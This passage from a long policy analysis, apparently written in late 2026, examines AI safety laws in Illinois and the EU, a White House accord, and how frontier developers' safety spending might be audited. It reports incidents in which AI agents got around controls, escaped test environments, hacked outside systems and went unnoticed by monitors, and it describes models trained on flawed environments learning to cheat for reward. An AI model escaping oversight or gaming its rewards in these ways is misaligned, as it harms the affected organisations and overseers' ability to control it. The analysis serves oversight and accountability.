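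A framework can still say very little about a required subject. The bill requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, so a company that rarely uses outside testers could comply by saying so. New York's demand for more detail should help against vague wording, but even a very detailed framework can set its danger thresholds so high that no model ever reaches them.

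The Illinois bill also requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Journalists, customers and employees can then compare the two versions and criticize the developer if it has weakened its commitments. In the model, a penalty from criticism of 10 for each unit cut from the promise was enough to keep the promise at 0.45 instead of 0.35. Real criticism may hurt a developer much less, especially if its competitors weaken their commitments at the same time. The justification also doesn't have to be good. A developer could write that its rivals had moved ahead, and this provision would give officials no power to reject that reason.

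The ban on misleading statements covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, not just its framework, so a developer that advertises a strict policy while following a laxer one risks violating it. But the bill exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a loosely worded promise can rarely be proven false.

These limits mainly guard against companies weakening their standards secretly or dishonestly. A company can still lower its standard openly, give its reasons and pass every audit, because Illinois requires auditors to check whether the company complies with its standard, not whether the standard is adequate. California's IVOs could eventually fill this gap, since the state will select them for their ability to assess risk as well as check procedures, but the law doesn't currently require developers to hire one.

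## The European Union: a regulator that can inspect and fine

Auditors in Illinois will check whether developers keep their own promises. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has an AI Office that can also judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. The office can test the model, order changes, and fine the company a share of its worldwide turnover. It has held these powers since August 2, 2026, but as of early December its only known use of them was to request information.

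### What developers must do

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies that train *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks. Article 55 adds duties for companies whose models pose what the Act calls *systemic risk*. Models are presumed to pose this risk mainly because of how much compute was used to train them. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The European Commission explains that they must also notify it when they know they are developing such a model. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

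The Act states the duties in general terms. The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they will comply. The Code's safety and security chapter, which Kodama and Chen summarize, covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

The Code requires a company to give its testers enough access, time, computing power and staff. Access can include a version of the model with few safeguards, and the Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. Qualified independent evaluators must also test each new model, with similar resources. A company can skip these outside tests if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The Code also excuses a company that searched early for a qualified evaluator and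 could not appoint one, but the company must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions rely on the developer's own account of its model or its search, so their strictness depends on how willing the AI Office is to check.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. Developers have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must report the theft of a model's files even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's SB 53 requires a report only if someone is. Developers must send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must explain the root cause and what the developer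 has done about it.

Each company defines which attackers its security will keep out. The minimum covers non-state outsiders, company insiders, and the model itself, which might try to copy its own files elsewhere. A company could therefore meet the minimum without being able to stop a foreign intelligence service.

The Code is harder to satisfy with vague promises than the American laws. It requires companies to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, according to the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It also requires them to give their risk management teams appropriate resources. This directly requires private safety investment, which neither California nor Illinois does, but the Code doesn't specify an amount.

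### From a question to a fine

The AI Office's mildest power is to request information under Article 91 of the Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, list the information required, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that hides a weakness in its answer therefore risks a fine for the answer as well as for the weakness.

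If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself, and the developer must give it access. The Commission can also interview company staff during an investigation, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Access to one model through a software interface would amount to little more than AAL-1 on the four-level scale of Brundage and colleagues. The Office would have to combine that access with internal records and interviews to find out whether the company's practice matches its documents.

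The Office can then require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). If the developer breaches these duties or refuses to provide information or access, the Office can fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The often-quoted ceiling of 7 percent applies to prohibited uses of AI, such as apps that make sexual images of people without their consent.

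### What the Office has done

In the year before its powers began, the Office held voluntary talks with developers, which the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. It sent its first formal requests three weeks after August 2. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, dates them to August 24 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), while Mondaq gives August 29.

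One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation, and monitoring after release. Another set, on training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined the dialogues. The total number of requests therefore overstates how much of this first round concerned catastrophic risk.

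The Commission did not name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relaying Euronews). Some lawyers argue that the Office has no authority over such testing accidents because the Act exempts research. On October 9, the Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel of independent experts to discuss loss-of-control incidents and whether people can still monitor new models (European Commission).

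On November 6, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She said the Commission could still open investigations, which suggests that the October "investigation" was an inquiry by letter.

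In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the Commission publishes the answers, they could become the best evidence yet of what developers changed.

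On December 2 the Commission sent requests to Apple, Google and Meta about apps that make fake nude images, but it did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). By that date it had not announced any evaluation of a model under Article 92, any order to change a model, or any fine under the rules for general-purpose models.

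### Can the Office check the answers?

Before its powers took effect, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a parliamentary answer reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. At the end of July, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the Office. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and it is building secure environments where it can test models itself.

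The Office has struggled to recruit staff. In autumn 2025, it was advertising salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading developers could easily earn more than $1 million. It could hire only EU citizens, and hiring took months, during which some candidates accepted other jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies advanced models, had about 250 staff at the time, roughly 90 of them technical, and could recruit people of almost any nationality for many technical posts. These figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Britain had built up more expertise than the EU, although it had no comparable law to enforce.

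Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. In November 2026, Pour Demain and other groups pointed out in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like compute use and test results. These groups campaign for strict enforcement, but Virkkunen's remarks about learning of incidents from the press support their point.

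Staff shortages matter even when fines are large. In the inspection game, doubling the inspector's cost per inspection doubled the rate of violations. Inspections are costly for an agency that needs months to understand one developer's systems.

### How much safety can a fine pay for?

For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3 percent of that, or €600 million. Safety work that costs €60 million pays for itself if it lowers the probability of this fine by at least 10 percentage points, because the expected fine then falls by at least €60 million.

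California's penalties are at most $1 million per violation. If we treat a dollar as equal to a euro, avoiding one penalty can't justify spending more than 1 million, even with daily audits that detect every violation. To recover a safety outlay of 60 million through avoided penalties, a developer would need to expect at least 60 separate violations, each punished with the maximum.

The next calculation brings in detection. Assume that safety work lowers the probability of a serious violation from 50 to 10 percent, a drop of 40 points. The most that a developer should spend on this work to avoid penalties is

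0.4 × probability that a violation is punished × size of the penalty.

| Probability of punishment | Fine of €600 million | Fine of €150 million | Penalty of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €24 million | €6 million | $40,000 |
| 50% | €120 million | €30 million | $200,000 |
| 100% | €240 million | €60 million | $400,000 |

The middle column may be more realistic, because regulators seldom impose the maximum. With a fine of €150 million, spending €60 million on safety breaks even only if the Office punishes every violation. The table also shows that inspection and fines strengthen each other, so a government gets much more from hiring inspectors if fines are already high. Raising the probability of punishment by one percentage point justifies another €2.4 million of safety spending under the largest fine, but only $4,000 under the California penalty.

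Developers also have to believe that the Commission would use its power. In July 2026, it fined Google a total of €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act. American paper mills became more careful after their state fined another mill, and AI developers may similarly treat Google's fine as a sign of how strict the Commission is. But large European fines on American companies have angered President Trump, and a developer might expect political pressure to protect it.

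Even a €600 million fine may be too small to make a company hold back an important model. It is about 11 days of turnover for the developer in the example, and delaying a leading model could cost more in lost customers. The maximum fine also depends on the previous financial year's turnover, which favors fast-growing companies. A developer whose turnover grew from €5 billion to €20 billion in a year would face a maximum of €150 million.

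Taking the model off the European market could hurt the developer more than a fine. If a fifth of its €20 billion annual revenue came from the EU, a two-month withdrawal would cost it about €670 million in sales, and some customers would not come back. Withdrawal also removes what a company gains by releasing a model too early. However, it would disrupt every European business that relied on the model, so the Commission would probably need strong evidence before ordering it. The threat is most credible for a new model that few customers use yet.

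### Signing, half signing and refusing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that has not signed may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

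If signing the Code made companies take safety more seriously, their published safety policies might show it. In December 2025, METR checked twelve such policies for nine common elements, including danger thresholds, protection of the model's files, and conditions for halting development. The table lists its findings for five developers alongside their decisions on the Code.

| Developer | Code of Practice | Elements present, out of nine | Code's four risks covered in the published policy |
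|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 9 | Weapons, cyberattacks |
| Google | Signed | 9 | All four |
| OpenAI | Signed | 9 | Weapons (biological and chemical), cyberattacks |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 6 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Meta | Refused | 9 | Weapons (biological and chemical), cyberattacks |

Meta refused to sign the Code, but its policy contained all nine elements. The policy of xAI, which signed the Code's safety chapter, lacked conditions for halting development, a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing, and a timetable for tests. Counting elements doesn't measure how demanding each one is or whether the company acts on it. Signatories may also cover the missing risks in documents they send only to the AI Office.

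The policies are also weak evidence of the Code's effect because many of the promises were made before it existed. Companies began publishing such policies in 2023, and sixteen of them agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies can also weaken their policies after signing the Code, as Anthropic did about half a year after the Code's duties began.

A better comparison would track the same safety practices at signatories and at Meta before and after August 2026. Self-selection would still be a problem, because companies that already do most of what the Code requires have the least to lose by signing. Meta is also the only large company that refused to sign, so a change there for unrelated reasons could be mistaken for an effect of the Code.

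The clearest documented behavior in line with the rules is disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before making them public, as officials confirmed in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This shows that the companies were willing to talk to the regulator before it could fine anyone, but not that they moved staff or compute into safety because of the Act.

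### Does compliance take people away from safety?

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI said the parts it did not sign were harmful to innovation. Developers can also argue that paperwork takes time away from making models safer. Few people can design a good test for a dangerous capability or investigate why an AI agent escaped its controls, and the same people have to answer the regulator's questions.

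Overlapping laws make this worse. If a loss of control led to a death, a developer might have 72 hours to report it in New York, ten days in the EU and 15 in California, each with its own definitions and forms. The EU would then expect regular updates while the safety team was dealing with the incident.

Suppose a developer moves 20 of its 200 safety staff to compliance, leaving a tenth fewer people for its other safety work. Replacing them at €1 million each would cost €20 million a year, or 0.1 percent of a €20 billion turnover. A company of that size can afford to replace them, so letting safety work shrink would be largely its own choice. For a developer with a turnover of €500 million, the same cost would be 4 percent of turnover.

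More spending cannot quickly increase the number of experts, though. If every developer hires 20 more, many will come from other developers, independent evaluators, or the AI Office. The industry's argument is therefore stronger for the field as a whole than for any one rich company.

However, much of what the Code demands is safety work. A company that finds the root cause of an incident, tests a model properly or protects its files has made the public safer, whatever the regulator does with the report. For a company already doing this work, the extra cost is mostly in writing it up, while for others the rule has prompted the intended safety investment. Shared rules can also reduce duplication. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from advanced technology, told Transformer that developers had expressed interest in using the Code as a baseline worldwide.

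This reply is weaker for research into dangers that no rule mentions. A safety manager with one free researcher and a deadline from the AI Office will probably assign that researcher to the four listed risks, even if other work would do more good. Total safety spending might rise while exploratory research shrinks. The Office can correct for this by changing its questions, as it did in November when it asked whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. It could also ask developers how many hours their safety staff spent on testing, security, research and paperwork before and after August 2026. The answers would show how much work the rules added and how much they displaced.

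## The 2026 AI agent incidents and the safety spending that followed

The summer incidents that the AI Office asked about also led OpenAI and Anthropic to halt some training and testing, tighten their security and move resources into safety between July and October 2026. No American law yet required an audit, so developers can evidently raise their safety effort without one. It is much harder to establish how much the two companies raised it, because neither publishes accounts that separate safety from other work.

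### Agents that left their test environments

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs and sending data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, some weeks earlier.

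OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to review the attack. Their analysis ran to 91 pages, but OpenAI limited it to events between July 7 and July 13 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), so the two groups could say little about why the company had overlooked earlier warnings.

Anthropic started checking its test records two days after OpenAI's announcement and disclosed three incidents on July 30. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces them to an outside evaluator's test environment, which was mistakenly connected to the internet. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of Representative Greg Casar. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos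 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during another test, for which the evaluators had deliberately given it internet access. Agents at Meta and Google also reached outside systems during testing or training.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests of dangerous capabilities, which are a form of safety work. These tests often require models with weaker safeguards, and evaluators may run the tests thousands of times. A law that demanded more testing could therefore create new risks unless it also covered the security of the tests.

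### Pauses and transfers of staff

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its frontier training and was shifting resources towards safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for completing them. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the company stopped this training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

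OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the company's longer-term plans to harden its research systems, monitor the reasoning that models write down as they work, train and test models more carefully for unwanted behavior, and put one central team in charge of incidents. The report also found that safeguards already used in OpenAI's public products would have recognized the July attack as unsafe. OpenAI had paid to develop these safeguards but was not using them on its own research agents.

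In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on October 1. Before resuming, it had teams of agents attack its defenses, and they found previously unknown software flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company concluded that agents had no easy route to the internet that would also hide their activity from its monitors. Agents might still have been able to get out by a harder route or one the monitors would detect. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a new offline setting for training and testing.

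OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI has called for developers to make a safety case before training, meaning a written argument, backed by evidence, that the planned run is acceptably safe. Neither California nor Illinois requires one.

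Anthropic stopped outside organizations from testing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own hacking tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By August 31, the outside and internal tests and most of the training had resumed, with a new filter that can block an agent's escape attempt and alert a person. Some training environments stayed closed until staff could review them or install a better filter.

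The company's largest documented transfer of staff began months earlier, in early April, when it started moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

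| Measure | Started | Size or length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves staff to security, reliability and privacy | Early April | About 150 product engineers, plus some researchers | Most teams were back by early summer |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | April | About a month | Staff repaired or removed more than 10 percent of environments |
| Anthropic pauses hacking tests and riskier training | After the July incidents | Several weeks for the training | Mostly resumed by August 31 |
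| OpenAI pauses training of models meant for release | August | Two weeks | Largest planned run restarted on August 28 |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models | September 20 | 11 days | Resumed on October 1 |

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7 percent of a year. That percentage overstates what the company gave up, because it could use at least some of the idle chips for other work. Anthropic's halt to hacking tests is even harder to count as safety investment. It reduced the chance of another accident, but the company also temporarily learned less about what its models could do.

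### What happened after the pauses

The pauses ended before outsiders had confirmed that all the problems were fixed. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have left hundreds of agents' actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its public products, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

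The incidents did not bring a lasting slowdown either. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had let METR see internal data and interview staff, but it redacted much of the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings and promised further safety measures. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement, the company ruled out slowing down alone and wanted any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

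Faster development does not prove offsetting. McCandlish attributes at least part of the acceleration to AI's help with research, and that help would have increased with or without better security. But if capability research doubles in speed and safety work grows by less, safety work falls behind even though the company is spending more on it.

Anthropic has some evidence that the repairs it made to training environments in the spring made its models safer. Many environments had flaws that let a model earn its reward by cheating. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments and then put it in simulated hacking tests. The model tended to break out and attack other systems, while the version without this training and several public models misbehaved less. This suggests that cheating in training can lead to dangerous behavior elsewhere. It does not show how many incidents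 the repairs prevented, because nobody tested a model trained on the mix of environments Anthropic would otherwise have used. The repairs also make models more useful to customers, so they would be hard to classify as purely safety spending.

### Why the companies acted

The incidents are the simplest explanation for the pauses. OpenAI paused after the July attack and again as soon as another model got out in September. Anthropic searched its records because a rival had reported an accident, much as the American paper mills reacted when a neighbor was fined, though here no regulator had fined anyone.

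The incidents cannot explain the transfer of 150 engineers, which began almost four months before Anthropic disclosed anything. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer as news from the August 31 post, but a before-and-after comparison that used the post's date would wrongly attribute the transfer to the incidents. Anthropic says it moved the engineers because its new Mythos model had become a target for well-funded attackers and its own use of agents had outgrown older controls. Theft of the model would have hurt the company directly, so it had a strong private reason to pay for this kind of safety.

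Customers do not seem to have punished Anthropic much for the incidents. According to Mowshowitz, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. That was slow growth by the company's standards, but he attributes this mainly to how its models compared with rivals'. Anthropic may still have feared losing customers or investors, since it was preparing to go public. The company cites the incidents in the risk section of its registration statement, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

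Pressure from staff is harder to date. By the end of August, many Anthropic employees and some of its leaders had signed a letter calling for a coordinated slowdown. The best-known protest came in September, when Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). His resignation came too late to have caused the August measures, but it may have influenced later pledges to admit outside evaluators.

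Developers had little reason in September to fear strict federal rules, because President Trump had just dismissed the danger as "a hoax" and rejected new regulation. But they did face state and European laws. Illinois had enacted its audit requirement in July, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them about two weeks before OpenAI announced its first pause. Regulation may therefore have played a part even without an American audit duty.

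Official inquiries probably influenced what the companies disclosed more than they influenced the first pauses. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, after the August pause had ended. The Australian parliament has also looked into the incidents. On September 30, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several developers. That investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so it could have affected the August pause if OpenAI already knew about the investigation.

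The order of events rules out a few causes, but it doesn't distinguish between those present in August. Comparing with a developer that faced the same laws but had no public incident would be more informative. If that developer made similar changes at the same time, law or industry-wide concern would be a better explanation, whereas the incidents would look more important if it changed nothing.

An accident can also change how a company later responds to audits. In the single-company model at the start, the developer removes 20 percent of faults without audits when its expected private loss *L* is 40. Suppose an accident convinces it that *L* is really 60, so it removes 30 percent. Audits that find half of the remaining faults and carry a fine rate *F* of 50 would have raised the share of faults the developer removes from 20 to 22.5 percent before the accident, but afterwards they lower it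 from 30 to 27.5 percent, because *F* is now smaller than *L*. The audits still leave fewer faults overall. Regular audits would also help if the company's fear faded and its estimate of *L* fell back towards 40.

### What is known about safety spending

The best available figure is still Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6 percent of its research and development compute, published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The sample week ran from July 13 to July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), so it ended just before Anthropic began searching for incidents. The figure could serve as a baseline for the company's response only if Anthropic measures a later week in the same way.

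News reports disagree about what another figure from the same post, 12 percent, measures. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that safety's share rose to 12 percent in research carried out by AI, and Ghaffary also gives a range of 6 to 12 percent for safety. EconoTimes instead interprets the figure as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which would make it irrelevant to safety spending.

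Even the 6 percent depends on how work is classified. When work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it calls the estimate conservative. Suppose another developer also spends 6 percent on pure safety research, plus 10 percent on work that serves both purposes equally. It could report 6 percent under Anthropic's rule, 11 percent if it split the shared work evenly, or 16 percent if it counted all of it as safety. An auditor comparing the three figures would see a large difference even though the spending is the same. Gan adds that the estimate relied on best-effort labels, so some work may be in the wrong category.

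By a rough calculation, safety work used about $320 million of computing at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, or 3.6 percent of the company's whole computing bill. This assumes that the sample week was typical and that research and development took 60 percent of the bill, about its share in 2025 according to an estimate that Gan cites. By comparison, 150 engineers at an assumed $1 million a year each would cost about $38 million for three months, as much as the company spent on computing in about 18 hours. Postponing product features may have cost far more. The compute figure would include neither cost, even though this was the company's largest known reallocation of staff towards security.

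Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does not fill the gap. According to the statement, the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. This legal status does not set how much the company must spend on safety. Gan notes that the company manages its compute as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The statement also mentions other safety costs, such as delayed releases and limited early access to new models.

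Outside estimates have similar gaps. Epoch AI, a research institute, divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else. It has no category for safety, and it cannot separate staff spending for Anthropic. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses published research as a substitute for spending data. A reader pointed out that his count probably missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, because they appear on a separate website. Published research also leaves out valuable security work that a company would be unwise to publish.

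Finke prefers the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades developers on their safety practices. These grades can help customers and officials compare companies, but they don't measure spending. A company might improve its grade by publishing a policy it already followed, or spend heavily on security the graders cannot see.

No comparable series exists for safety compute, staff or budgets, because developers use different categories and totals and have little reason to publish a number that might make them look worse than a rival. For example, OpenAI's old pledge of 20 percent and Anthropic's 6 percent cannot be compared because they are shares of different totals.

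### What an audit could measure

An auditor could start by requiring every developer to sort its work into the same categories, including one for work that serves both safety and capability. She could then check a random sample of computing jobs against their labels and interview the people who ran them. Gan likewise thinks auditing a rule on safety compute would mean checking both how the company divides its chips and whether its safety work also advances capability.

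Higher spending may still improve safety only a little. In Gan's baseline, doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth, because returns diminish and some learning needs no dedicated compute. The model assumes this relationship, but a regulator that rewarded spending alone would give companies a reason to pay for work of little value.

Auditors should therefore also check whether existing safeguards are running. Anthropic had filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for eleven months it did not run them on its contractors' chats, which numbered 133 million (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A report on safety spending would have included the cost of developing these filters without showing that a large amount of traffic bypassed them.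 The same was true of the product safeguards that OpenAI did not apply to its research agents.

| Measure | Example from 2026 | What could mislead an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week | Shared work, wrong labels, an unusual week |
| Staff time | About 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Some of the work would have happened for business reasons |
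| Delay | OpenAI's 11-day pause | The company may have planned some downtime anyway |
| Coverage of safeguards | Eleven months of contractor chats without filters | A filter can be running and still work badly |
| Time to detect an incident | About three months for Anthropic's earliest case | Nobody can count incidents that remain undiscovered |

Detection time is especially useful because it tests whether monitoring works. An auditor could measure it without waiting for a real accident by having a trusted team stage harmless violations in an isolated system. The team would not tell the monitoring staff when to expect them, and the auditor would record how many the staff caught and how quickly. A developer that detected 18 of 20 within an hour would have better evidence of safety than one that had only increased its monitoring budget.

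Such tests are also limited because real failures may look different from staged ones. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. It has since added tests for the behavior it missed. An auditor could check how well these tests work on models that Anthropic did not use to design them.

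## The White House Accord: audits without a limit on speed

On September 29, 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, six companies promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to have outside auditors check their safety controls. President Trump also signed the one-page document. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop stronger models. That may weaken it, because a developer that becomes safer can give up some of the added safety to develop models faster.

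### What the companies promised

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each promises four layers of controls and audits. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the wording. On December 3 the companies and the White House set dates for these controls and audits, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

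| Layer | Promise | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and faults get fixed | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
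| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure faults get fixed | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

In early December, all of these dates were still in the future. Each company's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for its minimum standards, so the first auditors may have little to audit against.

National Law Review points out that the accord has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. The accord also doesn't define an independent auditor, prescribe any tests or require anyone to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor. The accord thus includes some terms on coverage but leaves the frequency, depth and consequences of audits to the companies.

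Illinois law is stricter on most of these points, since it requires a yearly audit and a published summary and sets a fine. But the accord's audit could be the more useful test, because its auditor is supposed to find out whether the controls work, while the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own framework. The law and the accord may also reinforce each other. From January 2027, Illinois bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, so a signatory that falsely claimed a clean audit could break that law.

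The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the White House's task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has also commissioned a report on AI risk that will cover the control of models and accountability for them. According to the accord, turning its four layers into law may make sense over time.

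Two of the signatories had already promised more intrusive oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. METR's November review of Anthropic used internal data and staff interviews, some of the access an embedded evaluator would need. But one review doesn't show that outsiders are following the company's decisions from day to day. The dates set on December 3 cover the accord but not these pledges.

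### What the internal team would need

The accord's second layer resembles a bank's internal audit department, which is part of the bank but does not run the operations it checks. Such a department usually reports to the board so that managers can't easily suppress its findings.

The accord is less clear about this separation. It asks the internal team to make sure that the controls work and that faults get fixed. A team that repaired a filter and then reported on whether it worked would be judging its own work. A company can avoid this by leaving repairs to the engineers who run the control. The internal team would then test each repair and list the fault as open until the repair passed.

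The team would also need a complete list of the models in use, including research versions and internal tools. An outside auditor who samples a few systems can miss a gap like Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats. An insider could find one by comparing the list of models with a list of where each filter runs, which would take little money or compute.

Internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries, shares and promotions, so they too may have little reason to look hard for faults. One remedy, suggested by the Gujarat experiment, is for the external auditor to repeat a random sample of the internal team's tests and for the board committee to base the team's pay on how closely the results agree. Bonuses based on the number of faults found would have the same weakness as bounties for regulators.

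### Why each developer counts only part of the danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks whether the accord would slow the race between developers. Gan models three developers during a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. As in Gan's paper on safety compute, each developer puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. With this split, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months and better models speed up the research, so the second half of the capability gain takes about three months.

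The danger is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The *hazard*, the rate at which it occurs, is

(state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × *e*⁻ˢ,

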